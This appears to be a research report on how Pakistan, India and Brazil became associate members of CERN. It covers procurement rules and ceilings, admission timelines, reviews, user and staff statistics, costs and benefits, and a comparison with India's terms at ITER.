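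Suppose a French firm bids CHF 500,000, an Indian firm CHF 590,000 and a Greek firm CHF 595,000. France is well balanced, so the Indian firm can win the contract by lowering its bid to CHF 500,000. An initial Indian bid of CHF 610,000 would have been out of range. To qualify, a bid must draw at least 60% of its value from poorly balanced countries, so an Indian firm cannot simply resell French equipment.

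The rule gives a firm only a limited advantage. To use it, the firm must match the lowest bid, which can mean cutting its original bid by a sixth. The rule also covers many of an Indian manufacturer's strongest competitors, because 24 of the 36 members and associates are poorly balanced in 2026, including Germany and the United Kingdom.

Limited tendering gives countries with low returns more protection, because CERN invites bids only for goods and services from those countries, provided it expects enough competition. Until 2024 a country needed a coefficient below 0.4 to take part, and CERN rarely used the procedure. In *ILO Forum revision of Procurement Rules*, Lara counted one limited procedure among 180 price enquiries in 2018 and 14 among 150 in 2022. The 2022 procedures included tenders for computer servers and disk storage that led to six contracts. India was eligible that year and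 its return jumped, but Unnervik does not name the winners.

In June 2024 the Council unanimously approved new procurement rules, as Hartley, in *Streamlined procurement now helps us all*, reported. Limited tendering is now open to the 12 countries with the lowest coefficients. One aim was to avoid what CERN's procurement staff called a "yo-yo effect", presumably because a country could win one contract, rise above 0.4, lose its eligibility and sink again. There are still restrictions:

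- CERN wants at least four likely bidders for a price enquiry, and six for a formal invitation to tender.
- It does not expect to use limited tendering for more than a quarter of its procedures, or for 15% or more of their value.
- If it runs an open tender in parallel, it will reject a limited bid that costs too much more. The allowed difference is 20% for contracts up to CHF 500,000 and 10% for those above CHF 1 million.

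If two countries have the same coefficient and only one place is left on the list, a full member gets it ahead of an associate. India nearly lost its place this way in 2024, when it and Serbia, a full member, both had a coefficient of 0.53 and shared the last two places for countries with a known coefficient. If one more country had had a lower coefficient, Serbia would have stayed on the list and India would have dropped off.

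Brazil is on the 2026 list, but India is not. The list includes the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden, so India's coefficient is apparently now no lower than theirs. Pakistan can use neither form of help while it is at its ceiling. When an associate reaches its ceiling, CERN takes it off the list and moves the next country up.

### Why Pakistan runs out of room and Brazil does not

A contract of a given size takes up a larger share of the ceiling for a country that pays less. CERN's Finance Committee has to approve competitive contracts of CHF 1.5 million or more. One contract worth CHF 1.5 million would use up three-quarters of Pakistan's ceiling for 2026, but only 14% of Brazil's and 8% of India's.

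The five countries that CERN marks as having reached their ceiling in 2026 are Pakistan, Ukraine, Lithuania, Latvia and Cyprus, and each pays about CHF 2 million or less. Türkiye pays CHF 5.4 million and has not reached its ceiling, although its coefficient for 2019 to 2022 was 1.17, about twice Pakistan's. Whether the ceiling stops a country seems to depend on how much it pays rather than how good its industry is.

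In *ILO perspective* (2025), a joint presentation with Latvia's officer, Estonia's industrial liaison officer called the limit a "perpetual risk" for Estonia while it was an associate. Large contracts were "unreachable", and in the second half of the year even those worth CHF 100,000 to 200,000 became a problem. The cost of Estonians employed at CERN also grew every year, which left less for firms. Latvia, still an associate, has turned to research and development projects because it has so little room for ordinary contracts.

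India and Brazil have plenty of room for large contracts, so something else must be holding their firms back. Distance may be part of the reason, but returns don't consistently fall with distance. CERN's procurement report puts New Delhi 6,352 km away and Brasília 8,759 km, compared with 410 km for Paris and 130 km for Bern. Yet British firms are only 746 km away and have low returns, while Estonian firms are 1,918 km away and have done well. CERN also makes some allowance for transport costs by comparing prices before delivery, unless delivery would make the lowest bid over 10% more expensive than the cheapest delivered bid.

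Distance matters more for some of the things CERN buys, such as civil engineering, because builders have to work on the site. According to Mele, CERN spent about CHF 80 million on civil engineering in 2021, compared with CHF 37 million on information technology, CHF 19 million on mechanical engineering and raw materials, and CHF 18 million on electronics and radio-frequency equipment. Hartley said that local suppliers very heavily dominate civil engineering, industrial services and utilities. At a CERN forum for civil engineering firms in May 2023, 34 of the 48 companies that came in person were French or Swiss, and no Indian or Pakistani firm took part, even online.

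Work that people can do from anywhere suits India better. In 2025, CERN singled out five software development contracts as a success, and India is one of several countries involved in them. Three Indian companies also joined an online event for circuit board makers in 2023. India would probably reach a coefficient of 1 more easily if CERN spent more of its money on software and electronics and less on tunnels and buildings.

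Few Brazilian companies bid for CERN contracts. CERN had sent them 134 requests for quotation since 2024, but only 14 led to an expression of interest, according to CNPEM (2026), the research centre that runs Sirius, a Brazilian particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. By July 2026 the companies had submitted six proposals, all of which met the technical requirements, and had won two contracts. CNPEM works with CERN and wants the partnership to succeed, so its praise for Brazilian industry may be too generous, but it has no reason to exaggerate how few companies replied.

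Winning two contracts from six proposals is a respectable rate. It is more worrying that nine in ten requests drew no proposal. A firm must register in a database and qualify before it can bid, and a Brazilian manufacturer with customers at home may not think one distant laboratory is worth the trouble. Some products also have few suitable suppliers. Only one company in Brazil can make the ultra-high vacuum components that accelerators need, and it won one of the two contracts.

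Estonia's experience suggests that governments can do something about this. Its liaison officer found companies easy to motivate if someone matched each one to a particular tender, arranged personal contact with CERN's engineers and warned it about delays. In 2024, nearly all of Estonia's return came from five contracts, each with a different firm. Brazil has set up a platform to bring its suppliers together, but the country would need far more sales than Estonia to reach the same coefficient. India took several years to climb from 0.17, so it is too early to conclude that Brazilian firms will stay away.

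The coefficient may understate what some countries receive. *The Global Value Chains of CERN procurement* traced CERN's spending from 1999 to 2024 through its suppliers' own suppliers, and found that nearly all contracts went to firms in member countries but the economic benefits spread much more widely. For example, if CERN bought an Italian machine with Indian parts, India would earn money without improving its coefficient.

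The ceiling has a reasonable purpose. Without it, a country could pay a tenth of the normal dues and compete for everything, while the full members subsidised its industry. But it most restricts countries such as Pakistan, whose dues are so small that one good contract or a dozen jobs can reach the limit. It hardly matters to India or Brazil. CERN averages the return coefficient over four years but applies the ceiling every year. If it averaged the ceiling over four years too, Pakistan's limit would be about CHF 8 million for each period. Its firms could then win an occasional large contract, and Pakistan would still get back no more than it paid.

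## How did Pakistan, India and Brazil get in, and how long did it take?

Pakistan became an associate member of CERN about two and a half years after it applied. India took at most about two years, and Brazil took more than eleven. CERN usually takes about a year and a half to examine an applicant and decide, so most of the difference came from the countries' own governments.

### How CERN admits an associate

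The process begins when a government sends CERN an application. Then:

1. The Council appoints a fact-finding task force.
2. The task force visits the country and reports on whether it meets CERN's criteria.
3. If the report is favourable, the Council authorises the director-general to offer the country the standard agreement and settle the yearly payment.
4. The Council adopts a resolution admitting the country, by consensus.
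5. CERN and the country sign the agreement.
6. The country completes its own approval procedures and notifies CERN, and its membership begins.

Ireland, a recent example, applied on 25 November 2023, and the CERN Council appointed a task force the following month. According to the Council's resolution on Ireland, the task force reported in December 2024. The Council admitted Ireland in March 2025, 16 months after it applied. Chile's admission took slightly longer.

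Under the criteria Tsesmelis described in 2017, an applicant needs a solid base in particle physics, a sufficiently developed industry, a government willing to support basic research, and a long-term commitment to the field. Both CERN and the country must also stand to benefit. The criteria include no thresholds, such as a minimum number of physicists, so a lot depends on the task force's judgement.

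The Council can also attach conditions. In September 2016 it allowed the director-general to offer Lithuania the standard agreement. But it would consider admitting the country only once Vilnius University had a chair of nuclear and experimental particle physics (CERN Council, *Hundred and Eighty-Second Session of Council*, 2016). Lithuania got its resolution nine months later.

### Pakistan

Pakistan signed a cooperation agreement with CERN in 1994 and then helped build ATLAS and CMS, the two largest LHC detectors. Its contributions include detector technology and heavy mechanical parts, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The work with CERN is led by the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which runs the country's nuclear power stations and has taken part in its weapons programme.

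Pakistan's government applied for associate membership in February 2013. The CERN Council set up a task force on 19 September, according to its *Hundred and Sixty-Eighth Session of Council* (2013). The task force visited Pakistan early in 2014. Its members held talks with senior officials of the Atomic Energy Commission and visited several nuclear research institutions, according to Dawn's *Pakistan granted Cern's associate membership* (2014). The task force had to assess the country's particle physics, its industry and its government's support for basic research. Dawn's *Pakistan becomes associate member of CERN* (2015) says that Pakistan passed all three assessments.

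On 19 June 2014 the Council authorised CERN's managers to finalise the discussions, a stage that CMS, the collaboration that runs the CMS detector, called "the final stretch". Pakistan's foreign ministry announced that the country had become the first associate member from Asia, but it did not join until 13 months later. The Council adopted the resolution on Pakistan's membership on 18 September. Rolf Heuer, then director-general, and Ansar Parvez, the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, signed the agreement in Islamabad on 19 December, with Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif present, according to CERN Courier's *Pakistan to become associate member state of CERN* (2015). Pakistan joined on 31 July 2015, when its ambassador in Geneva handed over the ratification.

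### India

India had a longer record at CERN. Physicists from the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai have taken part in experiments there since the 1960s. India's Department of Atomic Energy signed a cooperation agreement in 1991, and Indian institutes supplied hardware for the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which occupied the tunnel now used by the LHC. The Tata Institute group also built part of L3, one of LEP's detectors, according to CERN's *India*.

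In 1996 India's Atomic Energy Commission agreed to help build the LHC. India also contributed to CMS and to ALICE, an LHC experiment on collisions of heavy nuclei, and it runs computing centres in Mumbai and Kolkata that process LHC data. The Council made India an Observer in December 2002 in recognition of this work.

India applied for associate membership about two years after Pakistan. It may have waited because it could already attend some Council meetings as an Observer, although the Council had decided in 2010 to phase out that status. *India becomes associate member of CERN, Geneva*, from India's Department of Atomic Energy, says that CERN invited India to become an associate. CERN's director-general reported contacts with India to the Council in September 2013 and again a year later.

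India's application was on the Council's agenda on 18 June 2015, together with the appointment of a task force. The task force's visit in February 2016 included an accelerator centre in New Delhi, according to domain-b's *CERN delegation discusses issues related to India's associate membership* (2016). In June 2016 the Council noted that India met the criteria and authorised the director-general to finalise the agreement once India and CERN had agreed on the yearly payment, according to the CERN Council's *Hundred and Eighty-First Session of Council* (2016).

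The Council adopted the resolution in September 2016. Sekhar Basu, chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general, signed the agreement in Mumbai in November. India joined on 16 January 2017.

### Brazil

Brazil's links with CERN are older still, at least through individuals. The Brazilian physicist Roberto Salmeron joined the staff in 1955, according to Mele. Formal cooperation started in 1990, with an agreement that let Brazilian researchers work on another LEP detector.

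Brazil began talking to CERN about a closer relationship in 2009, a year before the Council created the current associate status. After the 2010 decision, CERN Courier reported that the Council had "warmly received" Brazil's candidature. Brazil formally applied in 2012, and in 2013 the Council authorised talks on an agreement. The Council normally authorises talks only after a favourable report from a task force, so CERN had apparently judged Brazil eligible by then.

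The process then stopped for six years. Mele gives the dates of the pause but no reason for it. One possible reason is Brazil's deep recession, which would have made a new yearly commitment hard to defend, but the recession began in 2014 and the process stopped in 2013. Brazil also did not complete its accession to the European Southern Observatory, which it had agreed to join in 2010, so it may have had trouble joining foreign laboratories in general.

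The pause also did fairly little harm to Brazilian physics. CERN (2024) reports that Brazil's community of experimental particle physicists doubled in the decade before the country joined, and that about 200 Brazilian scientists, engineers and students worked on the four main LHC experiments. Brazilian companies could not bid for contracts during those years, but the scientists, who knew CERN best, could already work there under the cooperation agreement and had no urgent reason to press their government to end the pause.

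Talks with Brazil restarted in 2019. In September 2021 a task force reported that Brazil "continues to fulfil the criteria", and the CERN Council admitted it by consensus (*Two Hundred and Fourth Session of the Council*, 2021). CERN and Brazil signed the agreement on 3 March 2022.

Brazil did not complete its internal procedures within the year it was given, and in December 2022 the Council granted it another 12 months. Congress approved the agreement in November 2023, but The Brazilian Report (2024) reported that it was still awaiting President Lula's signature a few weeks before the new deadline.

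Brazil notified CERN on 13 March 2024, probably about ten days late. At its meeting on 21 and 22 March, the Council retroactively extended the deadline to 13 March so that Brazil's membership could start on that date (CERN Council, *Two-Hundred-and-Sixteenth Session of the Council*, 2024). A CERN slide announcing the news in Godinho's presentation *News from CERN* (2024) includes the note "process since 2012….".

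### Where the time went

| | Pakistan | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement | 1994 | 1991 | 1990 |
| Application | February 2013 | First half of 2015 | 2012 |
| Council resolution | September 2014 | September 2016 | September 2021 |
| Signature | December 2014 | November 2016 | March 2022 |
| Entry | 31 July 2015 | 16 January 2017 | 13 March 2024 |
| Application to resolution | 19 months | 15 to 20 months | About 9 years |
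| Resolution to entry | 10 months | 4 months | 30 months |
| Application to entry | About 2½ years | 19 to 24 months | 11 to 12 years |

CERN examined Pakistan and India at about the same pace as it later examined Ireland and Chile. It seems to have been no slower at first with Brazil, since it was ready to negotiate within two years of the application. The six-year pause accounts for about half of the total time Brazil's application took.

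Ratification accounts for another two years. India's Cabinet had approved the plan before the Council voted, so little remained to do afterwards. In India and Pakistan, the government can approve a treaty like this without a vote in parliament, while Brazil needs the approval of both houses of Congress and then a presidential decree. The scientific agencies may also have made a difference. The men who signed for India and Pakistan ran their countries' atomic energy commissions, which had worked with CERN for more than 20 years and were powerful enough to push ratification through.

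Brazil was slow to ratify, but not unusually so. The Council approved Ukraine's admission in September 2013, and Ukraine joined in 2016. Cyprus, which was joining the pre-stage to full membership, took three and a half years from resolution to entry and also needed an extension. CERN has been patient with governments that are slow to complete the process, and delay costs it only their dues.

Council approval to start the process does not always lead to membership. At the September 2013 session where it set up Pakistan's task force, the Council also authorised negotiations on associate membership for Russia. Russia was then further along than Pakistan, but it was still in discussions with CERN in December 2019 and never joined.

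### The five-year reviews

Pakistan's first review fell due in July 2020. The Council had named a task force in December 2019, but had to choose a new one in September 2021. The pandemic prevented a visit, so the task force met online in March 2022, except for one meeting that CERN postponed to April because the Council had called an extraordinary session on Ukraine. In September 2022 the Council heard that Pakistan still met the criteria and obligations of an associate, according to the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Ninth Session of the Council* (2022).

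Associate membership does not expire, so Dawn was misleading when it described the task force as considering whether to "extend" Pakistan's membership for another five years. Pakistan remained an associate during the two years its review was overdue. India also remained an associate when its review, due in January 2022, ran late. The Council received the result only in March 2024. India, too, still met the criteria, according to Godinho.

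A CERN task force visited Pakistan from 24 to 28 August 2025 as part of the country's second review. According to APP's *CERN task force concludes 2nd review of Pakistan's Associate Membership*, it went to the National Centre for Physics, a nuclear research institute, an engineering university, a laser institute, two universities in Lahore and a cancer hospital with its own small accelerator. Charlotte Warakaulle, then CERN's director for international relations, led the group and expressed satisfaction at the end of the visit. The published summaries of the Council's September and December 2025 sessions don't include a result, but in the first review the Council took about six months after the main meetings to reach its conclusion. Brazil's first review should come in 2029.

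How demanding these reviews are is hard to tell, because the Council publishes the conclusion but not the task force's report. When Lithuania passed its review in September 2024, the Council used almost the same words as for Pakistan.

The choice of reviewers is also a weakness. Warakaulle and Tsesmelis served on both the task force named for Pakistan in 2019 and the one that visited in 2025. They managed CERN's relations with its associates, so they knew Pakistan well, but they were partly judging the results of their own work. Four of the 2025 group's five members worked for CERN, and the fifth, Tadeusz Lesiak, was a Polish delegate to the Council. A task force with more delegates from member states, or with physicists from outside CERN, would be more independent.

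### Two nuclear-armed rivals

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and neither has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They became associate members of CERN less than 18 months apart. In both countries, CERN deals with agencies that have done weapons work as well as civil research. For example, India's representatives on its joint committee with CERN include an official of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, where scientists designed the country's first nuclear bombs.

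In *Pakistan Becomes the First Associate CERN Member from Asia* (2014), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the country's admission "an acknowledgement that Pakistan is a responsible nuclear State". The ministry also described it as recognition of scientists who work on civilian uses of nuclear technology, such as power generation and medicine.

CERN's criteria do not support this reading. They concern particle physics, industry and research funding, and the task force was not asked to assess how Pakistan guards its weapons or controls its nuclear exports. CERN's announcement when Pakistan joined in 2015 covered detectors, accelerators, training and contracts, and did not mention nuclear policy.

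The ministry had an understandable reason to want the endorsement, though. *Why CERN should make Pakistan a full member now*, an opinion piece from the Pakistani think tank CISS, complains that institutions built around the treaty have long excluded Pakistan. It names the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. CERN is a respected scientific body, and it offered Pakistan a place without requiring it to sign the treaty first.

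The Council's published summaries record no objection to Pakistan or India, and they do not mention export controls. The CERN Council's *Hundred and Seventy-Second Session of Council* (2014) says that the Council admitted Pakistan by consensus, and the summary for India two years later uses the same wording. This is weak evidence that nobody was worried, because the Council took both decisions in closed session, and a government with doubts could have raised them privately and then let the resolution pass. But no member used its power to stop either admission.

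There are several reasons why the members may have been fairly relaxed:

- CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so a new associate gains little secret knowledge.
- Physicists from both countries already worked there. The Council had made India an Observer four years after its nuclear tests, so it had already decided that the tests were no bar to closer ties.
- Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and has not signed the treaty either, became a full member in January 2014, eight months before the Council admitted Pakistan.

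Member states' own export laws presumably still apply when their firms ship sensitive equipment to India or Pakistan, so the Council could admit both countries without deciding whether to allow such exports.

The Council sometimes acts on political grounds. It broke with Russia, an Observer, after Russia invaded Ukraine, an associate member. India and Pakistan, by contrast, had been rivals for decades before either joined, and the member states knew this when they admitted them.

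Pakistan did not recognise Israel, which could also have caused trouble. Yet in December 2019 the Council unanimously appointed a task force to review Pakistan that included Eliezer Rabinovici of the Israeli delegation, according to the CERN Council's *Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Session of the Council* (2019). His selection was less surprising because he had helped to found SESAME, the laboratory in Jordan to which both Israel and Pakistan belong.

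It is unclear whether Rabinovici took part in the review. The Council approved a new review team in September 2021 without publishing the names, and at the same session it elected him as its next president. He was president when the Council accepted the favourable report in September 2022. The arrangement caused no visible trouble. The meetings took place online because of the pandemic, so Pakistan never had to decide whether to give an Israeli reviewer a visa, which may have prevented a dispute.

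Associate members have no vote, which also helped keep the rivalry between India and Pakistan out of CERN's decisions. Pakistan had been an associate for over a year when the Council admitted India, but it had no say. In an organisation where every member has a veto, the first of the two to join could have kept the other out.

Full membership for either country would remove this protection. If India became a full member, it could block Pakistan's promotion and would sit in the closed sessions where Pakistan's five-year reviews are presented. Pakistan would gain the same power over India if it became a full member first.

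## What have the three countries gained?

Associate membership has brought India and Pakistan some paid posts and training places at CERN, and it has given a few firms in the three countries a new customer. It has not clearly brought more of their physicists to the laboratory. Most of the scientific work the three governments cite began under cooperation agreements, before they paid any dues, so little of it results from associate membership.

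### Users

At the end of 2024, CERN had 158 users at Indian institutes, 141 at Brazilian ones and 35 at Pakistani ones (CERN, 2025). The table compares these figures with those in CERN's *A Worldwide Lab* for the end of 2016, a few weeks before India joined. The 2019 figures come from CERN's personnel statistics (CERN, 2020).

| Country of institute | Status | 2016 | 2019 | 2024 | Change, 2016 to 2024 |
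|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Associate from January 2017 | 194 | 186 | 158 | −19% |
| Brazil | Associate from March 2024 | 132 | 112 | 141 | +7% |
| Pakistan | Associate from July 2015 | 33 | 39 | 35 | +6% |
| Türkiye | Associate from May 2015 | 121 | 129 | 151 | +25% |
| China | Cooperation agreement | 209 | 367 | 472 | +126% |
| South Korea | Cooperation agreement | 155 | 144 | 184 | +19% |
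| South Africa | Cooperation agreement | 50 | 87 | 73 | +46% |
| Mexico | Cooperation agreement | 61 | 55 | 66 | +8% |

India has almost a fifth fewer CERN users than when it joined. The pandemic explains only part of this, because the number had already dropped from 207 in 2018 to 186 in 2019. It fell to 151 by the end of 2020, according to CERN's *Annual Users Statistics 2020* (2021), and has recovered very little since.

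Brazil's number rose from 112 in 2019 to 135 at the end of 2023, but that was before it joined. In its first year as an associate it gained six more. Pakistan's number has stayed between 30 and 39.

China's CERN users more than doubled without the country becoming an associate member, and Chile's tripled, from 19 to 58, before it became one. A country's physics community can grow fast without associate membership. National spending on physics probably matters much more.

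The number of users is a crude measure, though. In 2019 a third of all users spent 10% of their time or less at CERN, and physicists can analyse much of the data from home. CERN also counts users by employer. There were 370 users of Indian nationality in 2019 but only 186 users at Indian institutes, so about half of the Indian users worked for institutes abroad and had access through them, regardless of what India paid.

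### Jobs and training

Few people from outside the member states worked for CERN before the three countries joined. In 2014, the year before Pakistan's entry, nationals of all non-member states together made up 0.5% of the staff in CERN's main grades, or about a dozen people, according to CERN (2015). They held a larger share of the fellowships, about 9%, which are short contracts mostly for recent graduates.

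By the end of 2019, India had been an associate member for three years and Pakistan for more than four. CERN's personnel statistics for that date list Brazilians among the non-members.

| People at CERN by nationality, end of 2019 | India | Pakistan | All non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Fellows | 14 | 2 | 44 |
| Students and trainees | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Visiting and project personnel whom CERN paid at least in part | 22 | 35 | 258 |

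India paid 1.2% of contributions that year and had 1.8% of the fellows, but only 0.1% of the staff. Pakistan had almost as many people on the list as India, although it paid about an eighth as much. This helps explain why Pakistan later reached its ceiling.

Far more people applied than CERN could take. In 2019, 1,185 Indians applied for staff posts, and CERN selected one. Pakistanis made up 854 of the 2,992 applicants for fellowships, more than any other nationality, and two of them succeeded, a rate of 0.2% compared with 8% for all nationalities. Pakistan's low ceiling may have limited how many Pakistanis CERN selected, but India had much more room, so weaker or less suitable applications may also be part of the reason.

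The clearest gain is in the technical student programme, which lets university students do practical work at CERN. CERN selected 14 Indians for it between 2017 and 2019, and 12 Pakistanis between 2015 and 2019. All the non-member states together got eight places in those five years. But Indians and Pakistanis could probably have attended the summer student programme without associate membership, since non-members took almost half of its places in 2019.

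Before Brazil became an associate member, its students could already train at CERN for six months to three years under arrangements that followed the 2006 cooperation agreement. Brazil's research council, CNPq, chose them and paid for their travel and stay, as its president explained in *CNPq and Brazilian Participation in HECAP International Collaborations* (Galvão, 2024). Now that Brazil is an associate member, CERN can also pay Brazilian students itself.

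This training seems to benefit the people who receive it. In a survey reported in *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026), former CERN personnel estimated that they earned on average 4% more than similarly educated peers. An earlier study cited there used statistical methods rather than people's own estimates, and found that young researchers earned 7% more after an average of 3.4 years' training at CERN. Home countries benefit less if trainees stay in Europe, and neither result shows how many Indians or Pakistanis went home.

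### Science that came before the status

In December 2016, three weeks after India signed its agreement, the minister Jitendra Singh described to parliament the country's work at CERN, all of it done before India became an associate member. His reply, in Lok Sabha's *European Organisation for Nuclear Research* (2016), lists hardware for the LHC, two computing centres that were working 96% of the time, software for the computing network that handles LHC data, and a share in the discovery of the Higgs boson.

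The same is true of Pakistan's parts for ATLAS and CMS, and of the growth of Brazil's physics community, which happened while the country's application was mostly on hold.

Counts of scientific papers are no better a measure of what associate membership adds. Rosemberg and colleagues counted 160,860 publications and other outputs from CERN's research between 1989 and 2024, involving institutions in 128 countries, though only 36 countries are members or associates today. The large LHC experiments normally list all their qualified scientists as authors, so a country's paper count rises when its institutes join an experiment, whether or not its government has joined CERN.

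CERN also gives away much of its technology. For example, researchers anywhere can store data for free on Zenodo, a repository that CERN created, and more than 300,000 use it. India, Pakistan and Brazil benefit from such tools, but so do countries that pay CERN nothing.

These comparisons do not show what would have happened without associate membership. India might have cut its support for particle physics and lost even more users if it had no treaty commitment, but we cannot tell from the user figures. There is better evidence of a political effect in Brazil, where the country's entry brought physicists, the science ministry and the main funding bodies together within weeks to discuss how to fund the field.

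### What a CERN contract does for a firm

Economists have spent years studying whether suppliers learn from working with CERN, a demanding customer. Rosemberg and colleagues summarise earlier work by Florio, Castelnovo and others, who found that after working with CERN, suppliers, especially high-technology ones, developed new products, spent more on research and sometimes took out patents. The studies also found gains in productivity and profits.

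Rosemberg and colleagues then ran their own comparison. They took 815 firms that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024, with at least one order above CHF 10,000. They matched these with firms that had never supplied CERN but were in the same country and industry, were of a similar size the year before the first order, and were the same type of company. Any later difference between the two groups is their estimate of CERN's effect:

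- Suppliers' stock of patents grew by an extra 15%, mostly after about four years.
- Their intangible assets, such as software and patents, grew by an extra 63%, and this effect began within a year.
- Within five years of the first order, turnover was 14% higher, employment 13% higher and tangible assets 27% higher.

These effects are large for orders that could be as small as CHF 10,000, since such an order cannot raise a sizeable firm's turnover by 14% on its own. One explanation is reputation: 54% of the 502 suppliers who answered a 2024 survey said they had entered new markets after working with CERN. Another is that firms look for customers like CERN when they are already expanding. Matching firms by size does not rule this out, because firms of the same size may be growing at very different rates. The true effect is probably positive but smaller than the estimate.

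The survey has a similar weakness. About 72% of responding firms reported better technical expertise and 48% reported new products, but only a third of the invited suppliers took part, and those with a good experience may have been more willing to answer.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the three countries. *The Global Value Chains of CERN procurement* found that firms in member states won 94% of CERN's orders by value between 1999 and 2024. French and Swiss firms alone won 58%. India's share was about 0.2%, and the shares of Brazil and Pakistan were too small to show at one decimal place. So firms from the three countries can have made up only a small part of any sample of suppliers.

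The closest example among Rosemberg and colleagues' case studies is 2M Kablo, a Turkish maker of low-voltage cables that has supplied CERN since 2019. The company reported better technical standards and more credibility with foreign customers. An Indian or Brazilian firm that is little known in Europe might gain even more from having CERN as a reference. But suppliers learn partly by working closely with CERN's engineers, which is harder from another continent. A Pakistani firm also has little chance to build a relationship with CERN if orders stop whenever Pakistan reaches the ceiling.

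Even if the European results apply fully, the total gain depends on how many firms win orders. Brazilian firms had won only two contracts by July 2026, so the effect on Brazil's economy must be tiny so far.

### Is it worth the money?

Dividing each country's 2025 dues by its users at the end of 2024 gives a rough comparison of cost. India pays about CHF 116,000 per user, Brazil CHF 73,000 and Pakistan CHF 60,000. China had three times as many users as India and paid no dues.

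Critics could fairly ask why India should pay at all. The best answer is that Indian physicists use accelerators that the member states pay for. But that is an argument about fairness, and Indian ministers have tended to stress the benefits to India.

The question that Singh answered in 2016 came from eight members of India's parliament, who asked how far membership would open opportunities for Indian industry. He said firms would be able to take part directly in CERN's work, and the expertise they gained would help the Department of Atomic Energy and other scientific departments. He gave no price or target, so it is hard to hold the government to anything he said.

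### Brazil's other bill

In Brazil, the more serious worry is that the government pays CERN but does not reliably fund the physicists who work there. The dues do not cover new detector parts, computing, travel, students or the Brazilian institutes' share of the experiments' running costs.

Brazilian physicists and officials discussed this question at an online conference on 15 April 2024, a month after the country joined. The conference report, *Infraestrutura e financiamento em colaborações Internacionais em Física Experimental de Altas Energias* (Bediaga, 2024), says that Brazil had paid its share of running costs very irregularly, with long periods of debt that greatly harmed its research groups. It adds that joining CERN would make little sense if a lack of money at home kept Brazilian scientists from doing excellent work.

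Bediaga coordinates a network of Brazilian groups at CERN and would benefit from more funding, but Galvão, the head of CNPq, gave similar figures. He said CNPq paid a fixed US$180,000 a year for running the experiments, and the science ministry had added CHF 611,000 in 2022, though not as a regular payment. Together, the two sums are less than a tenth of the dues.

Portugal's particle physics community is about the same size as Brazil's, at around 250 people. Mário Pimenta, Portugal's delegate to the CERN Council, told the conference that one national laboratory coordinates the country's work in international collaborations, with about €6 million a year. Around €1 million of that goes on running costs, €2 million on projects and €1 million on grants for students and researchers. Portugal's dues are about €14 million, so it spends over 40 cents through this laboratory for each euro it pays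 CERN. The Brazilian figures leave out university salaries and many research grants, so the real gap between the two countries is smaller, but Portuguese groups can at least plan ahead.

Brazil's trouble comes partly from how it funds science. Several federal agencies and a foundation in each state award grants, which suit small projects better than ten-year commitments. At the conference, the state foundations offered to lead an agreement to share the running costs. CERN also proposed a new agreement to CNPq in May 2024, and Mele described it as a "clean slate" for CNPq's payments.

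Brazil can find larger sums for physics when the work develops its own industry. It committed R$87.4 million (about US$16 million) over 2024 and 2025 to liquid argon technology for DUNE, a neutrino experiment in the United States. At CERN, however, Brazil was paying in 2024 for access that its physicists could not fully use. Giving its CERN groups a steady CHF 2 or 3 million a year would probably produce more science than the dues themselves.

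### Calls for full membership in Pakistan

The Pakistani think tank CISS calls associate membership a half-measure and argues that Pakistan has earned full membership. It points to the country's engineers and scientists at CERN, its four centres that collaborate with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its repeated election to the agency's board.

CISS rests this case largely on Pakistan's nuclear record, which CERN does not assess. It does not address the cost, which would rise about tenfold, or the size of Pakistan's physics community. In 2020 all of Pakistan's CERN users came from three institutes, while India's came from 20. CISS would have a stronger argument if it pointed to the ceiling, which has at times shut out Pakistani firms and job applicants.

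### Why none of the three has become a full member

Full dues depend on the size of a country's economy, and all three countries have few particle physicists relative to theirs. The table compares each country's approximate full dues for 2026 with those of a member state that pays a similar amount.

| Country | Full dues (CHF million) | Users, end of 2024 | Member State paying a similar sum | Its users |
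|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 189 | 158 | United Kingdom | 1,029 |
| Brazil | 110 | 141 | Italy | 1,657 |
| Pakistan | 20 | 35 | Romania | 110 |

As a full member, India would pay about CHF 1.2 million a year per user, while the United Kingdom pays about CHF 180,000. If India had an extra CHF 170 million, it could do far more for its physicists by spending the money at home.

India's dues would also start rising before it got a vote. In the pre-stage to membership it would pay at least 25% of full dues, which would be about CHF 47 million in the first year. The Council might judge Pakistan's physics community too small for full membership, as it did Cyprus's. Estonia became a full member in 2024 with only 27 users at the end of that year, but its full dues are about a tenth of what Pakistan's would be.

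Ordinary associate membership has no time limit, so the three governments have no deadline for deciding. Their physicists can go on using CERN in the meantime.

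## What terms have these countries had in other shared facilities?

India, Pakistan and Brazil have each had the chance to become full members of another shared facility. India is a full member of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and contributes mostly by building parts for it. Pakistan helped found SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan that was short of money for years. Brazil agreed in 2010 to join the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs large telescopes in Chile, but never completed its entry.

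### India at ITER

India is a member of ITER, a project to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can work as a source of energy. Europe pays almost half of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States share the rest equally, according to the project description in Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*. The Indian government told Parliament that its share is about 9.09%, mostly in kind. Six shares of that size leave about 45% for Europe.

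The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives India a much stronger position than it has at CERN.

| | India at CERN | India at ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | About 10% of full dues, in cash | About 9.09% of construction, mostly in parts |
| Vote | None | A veto on the main decisions, a weighted vote on the rest |
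| Choosing the director-general | No part in it | Has to agree |
| Admitting new members | No say | Can block them |
| Jobs and contracts | Limited by the year's dues | No ceiling; staff posts take contributions into account |
| Leaving | One to two years' notice | Not in the first ten years, and it still owes its share of construction |

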